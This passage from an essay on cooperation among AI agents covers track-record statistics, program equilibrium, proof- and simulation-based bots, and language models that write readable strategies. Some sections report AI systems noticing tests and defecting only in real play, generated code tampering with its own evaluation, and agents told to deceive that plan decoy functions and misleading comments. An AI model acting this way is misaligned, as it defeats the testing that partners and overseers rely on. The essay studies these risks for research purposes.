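This is good evidence against fixed lists of moves, but not against writing rules by hand. The Bayesian Reciprocator learns about its partners, but its designers wrote down its values, its starting beliefs and the list of types it considers possible. Anyone can read the formula above, but to predict the next move, a reader has to know what the agent has seen and repeat its calculations. The agent also needs to know everyone's payoffs, which was easy in these simulations and would be much harder in Coins.

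### What a clean record is worth

The other half of the case for learned reciprocity is that we can judge a network by its past conduct, as we judge people, without reading its internals. A short record is often enough, because in all but the shortest games a partner can cooperate without being certain whom it faces. Partners can also share what they know. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models exchanged gossip about one another's conduct and cooperated less with a greedy agent the more they had dealt with it.

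An agent's record can be used to set a rough upper limit on how often it defects without provocation. Suppose it does so with probability p in each round, independently of the other rounds. The chance that it gets through n rounds without an unprovoked defection is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression that *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses for the chance that software passes n tests. With p = 1 percent and n = 299, this chance is 4.95 percent, so a clean record of 299 rounds excludes an unprovoked defection rate above 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

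| Rounds without a defection | Defection rate excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of ten more clean rounds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | above 10% | 35% |
| 299 | above 1% | 90% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% | 99% |
| 29,956 | above 0.01% | 99.9% |

This is reassuring when the stakes are ordinary. If the agent defects in 1 percent of rounds, its partner gets 0 points instead of 3 in those rounds, an average loss of 0.03 points per round. An owner can also run a network through 30,000 practice rounds, more than any human partner could play.

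The confidence level can mislead, though, when an agent is chosen for its record. If a marketplace lists 1,000 agents that all defect 1 percent of the time, about 50 of them will have a clean record after 299 rounds. An owner who trains many networks and advertises the one with the best record exploits the same effect.

A clean record against cooperative partners also doesn't show that an agent reciprocates, because an agent that always cooperates would have the same record. To find out whether the agent retaliates, a tester has to defect against it. Even if the agent's behaviour depends only on the previous round, that round has four possible outcomes, and testing the agent's response to each to the same standard takes 4 × 299 = 1,196 rounds, compared with four tests for a readable copy of TFT.

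The calculation also assumes that the rounds are independent. Three hundred rounds against the same friendly partner may be closer to one test repeated 300 times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that an assessor who assumes independence becomes ever more confident as failure-free tests accumulate, while a cautious assessor who doubts it may become more confident at first and then lose almost all confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds the same pattern. Confidence can fall because a very long run of successes is what an assessor would expect if every test was checking the same thing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, keep independence but replace the single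 starting belief with a collection of them, then calculate the worst-case probability that the software will go on working without failure.

None of these methods can show how an agent will behave in situations unlike those in its record. Suppose one round is worth 1,000 times the usual amount. Even at a 1 percent defection rate, the expected loss is 30 points, as much as ten ordinary rounds of cooperation earn. And that rate may not apply, because an agent that has learned to respond to payoffs could behave differently when so much is at stake. For that round, the partner needs other evidence, such as a proof about the network or a deposit from its owner.

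A partner can limit the risk by raising the stakes gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy a system in stages and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat bolder prediction. After n clean rounds, a partner can rule out defection rates above roughly 3/n, so with ten times as many clean rounds it can risk ten times as much for the same expected loss. This works well against accidental failures but badly against an agent that is waiting for the stakes to become high enough, a problem also faced by people who extend credit to strangers.

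A record may also stop applying when the owner replaces the network. The same work on self-driving cars describes ways to carry evidence over from an old version to a new one, but some of them require assuming that the change was an improvement. A partner that can't check that assumption has to start a new record, though it may notice the change quickly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that language models detected a switch in their partner's strategy within a few rounds. In a long game with ordinary stakes, a few bad rounds do little harm, so a partner can manage with a record alone.

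## The case for programs that read each other

When two agents meet only once, neither can build up a record with the other or retaliate after being cheated. Researchers on program equilibrium study whether such agents can still cooperate if each reads the other's program before either moves. An owner who submits a program built to cheat can then expect the partner's program to respond to it.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count software code, model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, regardless of who or what wrote them, provided that each side can see the other's internal workings. A partner must be able to make its own move depend on the rule, so a trained network with published weights may qualify even when ten lines of hand-written code on a private server may not.

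### Choosing a program instead of a move

Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, defined program equilibrium in 2004. Two owners each submit a program. Each program receives the other's text as input and then cooperates or defects, and the owners collect the payoffs. Write U₁(A, B) for the first owner's payoff when the owners submit programs A and B. The pair is a program equilibrium if

U₁(A, B) ≥ U₁(A′, B) for every program A′ that the first owner could submit instead,

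and the same holds for the second owner. This is the usual equilibrium of game theory, also called a Nash equilibrium, except that the owners are choosing programs instead of moves. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to defection leaves the partner's move unchanged. An owner who switches programs changes what the partner's program reads, and so may change what it does.

The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the partner's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit it. Each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so Ann and Ben each get 3. If Ann submits any other text, Ben's program defects, and she can get at most 1, by defecting herself. The same is true for Ben, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

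Suppose Ann adds a comment to her code, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each owner gets 1, even though the comment didn't change how either program makes its decision. The same thing happens if one owner writes in C++ and the other in Python (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

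CliqueBot checks only whether two programs are identical, so it could compare two files of ten million weights as reliably as two ten-line programs. A partner can therefore condition its cooperation on a network that no human can interpret. But if Ann retrained her network from a different random starting point, the weights would differ and cooperation would end.

Openness also doesn't guarantee a good or fair result. Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can also give the owners any payoffs they could get by choosing their moves independently, including at random, as long as each owner gets at least what it could secure against a hostile partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. For example, Ann's program could flip a coin to choose its move while Ben's cooperates, with each set to defect against any other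 program. Ann averages 4 and Ben 1.5. Ben can't do better by switching programs, because Ann's would then defect and he would earn at most 1.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise a cooperative partner however the partner's owner had written it. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never gets the sucker's payoff, because it cooperates only when its partner does.

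A search through every possible proof might never end, so Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. This version is usually called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a limit of 10 characters is too short to prove even that a program that always defects will defect. A billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be ample.

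When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It looks as if each must wait for the other, so that both run out of proofs to check and defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. If k is large enough, both programs cooperate. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find proof that its partner cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. So by reading the two programs, we can prove that *if* their cooperation is provable, they cooperate.
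2. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, covers statements of this form. If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.
3. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The second step seems to produce a proof from nothing, so here is why the theorem holds. Logicians have a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves, so we can let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, and so prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 1 they then do cooperate. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, both programs cooperate.

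The regress stops because neither program has to wait for the other to run. Each searches for a proof, a finite piece of text that exists whether or not anyone has found it. Critch showed that the argument still works when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is above some threshold.

DupocBot can cooperate with a wider range of programs than CliqueBot can. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different proof systems. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will too. If a neural network would cooperate with DupocBot but DupocBot can't prove it, DupocBot defects and the network's owner gets 0 instead of 3. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives owners an incentive to make their agents legible. That incentive is also the best argument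 for hand-written rules in this literature, although it depends on enough other owners using proof-based programs.

These programs are far from practical use. Duclaux and colleagues describe the proof search as finite but computationally impractical, and they proved theorems about how their programs would behave without running the searches.

### Five lines that experts misjudge

Such a program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its code is readable. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule, cooperating unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

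Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled this for a specific proof system by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The swap turns each program into the other and every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 5 and CupodBot 0.

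Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper's account of a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with a partner who always cooperates, but it defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. If the program finds the proof, it defects, and any statement beginning "if I cooperate" is then trivially true. Finding a proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so Löb's theorem applies again. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check their results, using about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, mostly written by language models.

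Each of these programs is about five lines long, yet specialists still mispredicted how one of them would behave. TFT is easy to predict because it responds to a move that has already happened. A program that responds to what it can prove about another program may be just as short, but to predict it, a reader has to work out what the proof search will find.

Barasz and colleagues' other design, PrudentBot, has a similar problem. They thought FairBot missed an opportunity with partners who always cooperate, since it could get 5 by defecting against them. PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot exploits it, though an overseer might well prefer FairBot. The second proof often has to establish that some other search will fail, which can take more text than the search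 itself. Duclaux and colleagues find that if both of PrudentBot's searches have the same length limit, whether two copies cooperate depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

The other way to repair CliqueBot is to run the partner's program and see what it does. The obvious version never finishes, because Ann's program runs Ben's, which runs Ann's, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the partner's program with its own text as the input and copies the result.

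Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Nine times out of ten, Ann's program simulates Ben's. The simulated program is just as likely to simulate Ann's, and the chain continues until one program cooperates without running a simulation. Each program above it then copies that cooperation, back to the start of the chain, so both programs always cooperate. The chain contains ten programs on average and has about 1 chance in 38,000 of running past 100.

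Oesterheld compares this program to TFT, which also starts by cooperating and then copies. The probability of going one level deeper, 1 − ε, plays the part of the discount factor δ. To see this, let p be the probability that a partner cooperates after reading the ε-grounded FairBot's text. The partner's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so p is the same in both. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner's average payoff is

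1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

Cooperating every time (p = 1) gives the partner 3 and is its best choice if ε is at most 1/3, or equivalently if 1 − ε is at least 2/3. The same 2/3 threshold makes steady cooperation the best reply to TFT. At ε = 0.1, a partner that always defects gets only 1.4, and the ε-grounded FairBot's owner averages 0.9, compared with the 1 that DupocBot would get.

A program that simulates its partner only needs to run it, not understand it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this a practical advantage over proofs, which may be difficult or impossible to find for a large neural network. Oesterheld had also argued that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Critch and colleagues replied that a proof search can take less computation if it starts with the hypotheses most likely to resolve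 the circularity.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others with probability 1 − ε, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, and the number of simulations may grow without end. Simulating only one partner, chosen at random, would stop the growth, but a program that sees that partner defect can't determine whether the partner defected first or was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues give every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many imaginary earlier rounds to simulate, then passes on a shortened sequence so that its simulations cover fewer rounds and eventually stop. This method achieves nearly everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but no simulation-based program can achieve all of it without shared random numbers.

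### Which programs recognise one another

| Program | What it needs from its partner | When it gets the sucker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | A text identical to its own | Never |
| **DupocBot** | A program it can prove will cooperate | Never |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | A program it can run | With probability ε, against a defector |

Owners may not agree on which kind to use, so it matters whether the kinds cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that they mostly do, setting aside limits on proof length. When DupocBot meets the ε-grounded FairBot, it can prove that if it cooperates, its partner will too, since the partner either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its partner will, so the existence of such a proof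 would lead both to cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists.

CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot can also fail to cooperate. PrudentBot requires proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates even with a defector with probability ε. If PrudentBot requires certainty, it therefore defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot defects in response with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld fixes this by lowering the probability of defection that PrudentBot requires to 1 − ε or less. With ε = 0.1, the two programs cooperate if the required probability is at most 90 percent.

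### When a partner can't see the change

All these programs need to read or run their partner's program. Many agents will reveal much less, perhaps only their answers to test questions. Duclaux and colleagues have proved a theorem about such cases.

In this model, each program receives some information about its partner, which may or may not identify the partner exactly. An owner has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the partner but makes any move the owner chooses, whatever the original program is and whatever information that program receives. The theorem states that if both owners have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that neither owner chooses its program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual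 defection.

To prove this, suppose both programs cooperate in an equilibrium. Ann could switch to a program that looks the same to Ben's program but defects. Ben's program would receive the same information, so it would still cooperate, and Ann would get 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. This argument fails under full transparency because no two different programs look the same.

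One owner who can deviate undetected is enough to prevent cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such an owner always makes its best move against what the partner does, which in this game is to defect. The partner then does better by defecting too. If Ann's program remains hidden, Ben gains nothing in a single round by publishing his rule, however clear it is.

Now suppose Ann's agent is a neural network on her own server, and Ben can query it with 10,000 test inputs before they play one round on an input he hasn't tested. Ann can substitute a network that gives the same 10,000 answers but defects on the real input. If the test results persuade Ben to cooperate, Ann profits by making this switch, so if he understands this, he defects. Ten million tests wouldn't help him either if the real input was not among them.

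A test is useful when Ann can't tell it from the real round. Suppose Ben draws one test input from the same pool as the real one, and his program is bound to copy her network's move on the test. If her network defects on a share f of the pool, she averages 3 − f − f², so she does best by never defecting. A single test that the network can't recognise is more useful to Ben than 10,000 recognisable ones. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to notice that they are being tested. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same weakness, since a partner that detects it is in a simulation can cooperate there and defect in the real game.

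This is the strongest formal argument against trusting an agent in a one-off encounter when its rule is hidden. A clean record puts a bound, at some confidence level, on how often an agent defects by accident, but here the owner chooses where it defects. More tests or better statistical methods help only if they reveal something the owner can't fake. The argument applies equally to hand-written and learned rules. A secret copy of TFT is no more trustworthy than a secret network, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network with published weights if a partner can check that those weights will determine its move.

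The theorem doesn't cover owners who randomise between programs, but the equilibria that preserve the value of commitment when inspection is slightly unreliable are randomised ones. It also assumes that an owner loses nothing by substituting another program. If Ann had to forfeit a deposit of more than 2 points for defecting, she would no longer gain by cheating a cooperator. Most agents will also be only partly transparent, and when Duclaux and colleagues simulated such cases, cooperation generally increased with transparency.

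### What repetition restores

In a longer game, Ann can hide her program, but Ben still sees her moves. If he plays TFT and δ is above 2/3, she gains nothing by substituting a network that defects, even if he could never have detected it in advance.

This is consistent with the theorem, because we can treat the whole repeated game as the original game, with a list of strategies as the possible moves. Hidden programs can still produce only Nash equilibria, but these now include cooperation between two TFT players. Dafoe and colleagues describe TFT as a self-reinforcing norm for this reason, and note that linking one game to others can have the same effect as repeating it. Countries link games in this way when they negotiate over trade at the World Trade Organization.

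Repetition deters defection only while the future losses from defecting exceed the immediate gain. Suppose that, at δ = 0.9, one unexpected round is worth m times as much as the others. Defecting in that round gains Ann 2m points. If Ben plays TFT, she can return to cooperation at once and lose only 3 points in the next round, worth 2.7 after discounting, so defecting benefits her if m is more than 1.35. If Ben would retaliate forever, she loses 2 points in every later round, worth 18 in total after discounting, so he can deter her until m reaches 9. Above that, no retaliation he could threaten is enough, and he is as unprotected as in a one-off game.

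### When reading reveals too much

In the cases so far, an owner who reveals its program gives up only the chance to cheat. But negotiating agents often have private information too, such as the highest price they would pay. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to such cases.

Their example is a dispute over territory, where one country doesn't know how strong the other's army is. Suppose a strong army would win a war 80 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent, and that fighting costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. A weak country would accept 10 percent of the land to avoid war, but a strong one would want at least 70 percent. If the first country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is strong, it does best to offer 10 percent and risk a war. If the rival turns out to be strong,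 they fight, and the first country can expect to end up with 10 percent of the territory's value and the rival with 70 percent. Both would have been better off splitting the land 25 to 75.

The strong country could prove its strength by inviting inspectors to see its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences that the other side could attack. If it would lose 0.2 in an attack, it would end up with 0.55 even after winning the better split, so it prefers to fight rather than allow the inspection.

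DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. The strong country commits to a device that reveals its information only if the other country's device is committed to the agreed split and to not attacking. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. They prove that devices like this let the players reach any feasible result that leaves each of them, given what they know privately, at least as well off as the worst punishment the others could impose. That includes every efficient result, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

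The devices in this proof recognise each other by their exact identity, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a version of the ε-grounded FairBot that checks whether its partner would disclose its information and carry out the agreed action. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, this version sometimes discloses or cooperates unconditionally, so a partner can exploit it slightly. The partner can gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by submitting a different device, where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.1 points.

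Sharing the program can defeat the purpose, because a partner who reads the code may find the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an owner can publish only the strategy. Alternatively, both agents could place copies of themselves in a secure environment where the copies can inspect each other fully but can report only what their owners' rules allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would erase its contents. Both arrangements still require showing that the shared code controls the agent, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list as a separate obstacle.

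A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, and they also doubt that agents from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated. They think their program could still work with neural networks if a designer wrote the checks on disclosure and cooperation by hand and training determined how the agent acts. Hutter took this approach in 2021 with simpler simulation-based programs.

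## The case for readable programs found by search

Writing some parts of an agent by hand and training the rest still leaves the trained parts unreadable. Some researchers instead have a language model write the whole policy as code, test it, and ask the model for a better version. They find the policy by search, much as training finds a network, but the result is a program that a person can read. On this view, designers don't have to choose between writing a rule and learning one. The language model's weights shape the program but play no part once it is running, so a partner or overseer can ignore them and read the code. (Other researchers start from a trained network and distil it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.)

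### Writing, testing and revising

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tried this in two games with ten agents each. One was Cleanup, the game with the polluted river. In this version, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it fires a beam, which can be either a cleaning beam that removes waste or a penalty beam. An agent hit by the penalty beam loses 50 points and is out of the game for 25 steps. In the other game, Gathering, agents collect apples that regrow on a timer, and can remove a rival for a while by hitting it twice with a beam.

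The search repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes a Python function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action.
2. Software checks the code for forbidden operations, such as opening files, and runs it for 50 steps to catch crashes. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. All ten agents run the function in games of 1,000 steps.
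4. The model receives its code and the results, and writes a revision.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best programs, which reached an average efficiency of 2.75 in Cleanup after three revisions. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, so each agent earned about 275 points over the game. Gemini's unrevised programs averaged 0.45. Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each situation, scored −0.16. In Gathering, the best programs scored 4.59 and Q-learning scored 0.77.

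The feedback given to Gemini made a large difference. When it included only the average reward, Gemini's Cleanup programs reached 1.79. The programs that reached 2.75 came from runs where the feedback also included measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward and how long the apples lasted. Gallego's explanation is that a poor score can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and the extra measures help the model distinguish the two cases.

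The comparison with Q-learning is weak evidence against learned policies. The Q-learner saw eight hand-picked features of the game, while Gallego's programs could see the whole map and call ready-made route-finding functions. It trained for 1,000 games with a much simpler method than the deep networks Eccles and colleagues used. The other simple baseline was a program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans. The experiment shows that search can find good readable code for Cleanup, but not that such code beats a well-trained network. Gallego also found that generated code can tamper with its own evaluation, so anyone running such a search must protect the test as well as read the program.

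### Dividing the work is not reciprocity

In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had a coding agent improve the search itself by rewriting the prompts, feedback and helper functions. When the goal was the group's total reward, efficiency in Cleanup rose to between 3.1 and 3.2 with either of the two main language models. The best of these programs kept the same agents cleaning throughout. Its agents earned 325 points on average, but the worst-off agent lost 182. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, the best program rotated the cleaning among agents. The average fell only to 319, and the worst-off agent earned 296.

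The rotation is easy to work out by hand. Each agent has a number from 0 to 9, and its role at any time is

role = (agent's number + number of completed 50-step shifts) mod 10,

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. Agents with role 1, 4 or 8 clean, and the others collect apples. Agent 3 therefore starts by collecting, cleans from step 50 to step 99, and cleans again from step 250. Every agent spends 300 of the 1,000 steps on cleaning duty.

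These programs respond to other agents in different ways:

| Program | What an agent does | How it responds to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering, fuller feedback** | Collects apples that are closer to it than to anyone else | Adjusts its territory as they move |
| **Gathering, reward only** | Collects in a fixed strip and attacks agents within range | Flees when one more hit would remove it |
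| **Cleanup, reward only** | Cleans if it is one of four set agents and waste is high enough | Cleans more if they let waste build up |
| **Cleanup, highest total** | Cleans if its number is low enough, with more agents joining as waste rises | Cleans more if they let waste build up |
| **Cleanup, best for the worst-off** | Cleans in 50-step shifts | Keeps to its shifts whatever they do |

None of these is a reciprocity rule. The Gathering program that flees does react to attacks, but it also attacks agents that have left it alone. The programs that clean more as waste rises do the opposite of retaliating, because when one agent stops cleaning, others make up for it.

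Nothing in the search favored reciprocity, because one function controlled all ten agents and none could defect on its own. Gallego acknowledges that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, and that the resulting cooperation is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The instructions also required the model to choose each action from the current state, which does not record who cleaned earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich had pointed out the same obstacle in Coins.

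Still, the rotation gives reciprocity in Cleanup a clear definition of a breach, which it had lacked. If agent 3 is picking apples at step 60, anyone who has read the schedule can tell that it is shirking. A designer could add a few lines that fire the penalty beam only at an agent that skips its shift. Gallego leaves experiments with agents that run different programs to future work.

### Search when each agent has its own program

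Language models write reciprocity rules when each player has a separate program. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma in English, then had GPT-4o turn the descriptions into Python. One purpose was to let users inspect and test a strategy before deploying it. The researchers requested 25 each of cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies for every combination of model and prompt style.

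The cooperative and neutral strategies tended to cooperate in the first round and then roughly follow tit-for-tat. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other at least 99 percent of the time, but with aggressive ones only about 40 percent. The researchers had to fix some bugs by hand and discarded strategies whose intention was unclear. A partner should therefore read the code rather than the English description, which may not match it.

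Some of the strategies, like tit for tat (TFT), handled accidental moves badly. When every move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped, the average score of Claude's cooperative strategies against each other fell from 2.99 points a round to 2.07. With the same rate of mistakes, Claude's strategies averaged 2.51 when the prompt described a real situation, such as trade talks, instead of a game.

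Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had DeepSeek-V3 write looser versions of CliqueBot that cooperate if the partner's code looks similar enough to their own. In ten games of 20 rounds, pairs of separately written programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, although nobody had agreed on a common text.

### How well language models read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well language models can read strategies, using a benchmark called SPARC. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, averaging 76 lines each. A model reads a strategy's source code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

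| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step** | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best. Its score fell by only about 3 points when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless string, so the model wasn't relying mainly on labels such as "TitForTat". It may still have recognised famous strategies by their structure.

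Models were less accurate on the 85 programs that use chance, for which the right answer can depend on luck. For example, a program that has a 5 percent chance of defecting in each round has a 60 percent chance of playing ten rounds without defecting.

Models newer than o4-mini would probably score higher, but SPARC doesn't test whether a model can tell that a program will retaliate, because TFT and a program that always cooperates both count as cooperative. Also, a model that always gave the more common answer would get at least half the questions right.

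### What agents wrote when told to deceive

The people who wrote the library's strategies had little reason to disguise them. To see what happens when agents do have a reason, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. Each pair went through ten stages, and from the second stage on, each agent could read the other's previous program before writing a private plan in English and turning it into code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponent where that would help.

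GPT-4o, which judged the programs with access to the private plans, found that the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. They gained little from this and did not score much more than their opponents in either game. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. In simulated populations where successful types spread, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced the others in Coins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a population of deceptive agents could persist, as could a population of cooperative ones.

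One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in Coins and hide this behind a decoy function and a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program had neither, and the prediction was visible in the code. Two of its lines also assigned 1 point to taking a coin of the agent's own colour and 2 points to taking one of the opponent's, so a reader could see that it preferred to defect. This was a clumsy attempt by one model, and a more capable model might have carried out the plan.

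### Whether 88 percent is enough for a commitment

In a long game, a partner can benefit from a reader with 88 percent accuracy. Suppose half the programs it meets play TFT, the other half always defect, and the reader identifies each kind correctly 88 percent of the time. When the reader reports TFT, the partner can be 88 percent sure the report is right. Cooperating at once then beats testing the program first if the game lasts at least three and a half rounds on average. If only one program in ten plays TFT, the partner can be only 45 percent sure after the same report, and should test first.

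A single round is harder. The owner again submits either a conditional cooperator or a constant defector. If the partner's report is right with probability q, there is an equilibrium in which the owner submits the conditional program with probability q/(2 − q). The partner always cooperates after a good report and cooperates with probability (3q − 2)/(3q − 1) after a bad one.

| Accuracy of report | Owner submits a defector | Partner cooperates with a defector | Owner's average | Partner's average |
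|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 2% of games | 1% of games | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| **88%** | 21% of games | 10% of games | 2.85 | 2.36 |
| **70%** | 46% of games | 17% of games | 2.45 | 1.62 |

At 88 percent accuracy, both sides still do much better than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. But the owner cheats the partner in a tenth of all games, so this is a weak commitment. The equilibrium disappears if accuracy falls below two-thirds.

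These figures assume that the reader's mistakes are random and that the owner can't predict them. But a language model may make the same mistake each time it reads the same program, and the owner may have access to the same model. If the model misjudges 12 percent of defectors, an owner who keeps writing new ones will need about eight attempts on average to find one that passes. The owner could automate this with Gallego's method, using the reader's verdict as the score. An accuracy of 88 percent on ordinary programs therefore offers little protection against such an owner.

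Misreadings also hurt honest owners. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies players who publish their strategies in ordinary prose. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one shares its money with the other. With Glass's payoffs, a player loses about five times as much when someone wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with someone else. These payoffs, like DupocBot, give honest owners an incentive to be legible.

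In a short game, a partner with the code can check what the program does by running it, without relying on a model's assessment. The partner's moves over ten rounds can form 1,024 different sequences. If the program uses no randomness and responds only to the moves, running it against each sequence shows everything it can do in that game, including how it retaliates. The same check works for a network with published weights. A 50-round game has more than a quadrillion sequences, which is too many to run, so somebody has to read the code.

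### When the code gets longer

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Prisoner's Dilemma games, the agents' programs became simpler from stage to stage as the agents settled on short rules like TFT. In Coins, the programs became more complex until the last stage, as the agents tried to account for positions, new coins and the opponent's movements. Search therefore produced more complicated code in Coins, where designers have more reason to want help than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which they could already write a good rule by hand. SPARC covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its scores don't show how well a model would read the Coins programs.

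The part of a long program that matters most to a partner may be short. In the rotating Cleanup program, about a dozen lines set who cleans and when, while the rest compute where to walk and which way to point the beam. An overseer can check the schedule by hand but would have to run the program to predict an agent's exact path.

An exception far from the main rule can mislead a reader. In one of Gallego's Gathering programs, each agent collects apples in its own territory, but the end of the program lets it take apples from anywhere if there are none left there. A partner that read only the beginning, or a summary that left out the exception, would wrongly think the apples in its own territory were safe.

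## How much of a hand-written rule is in fact learned

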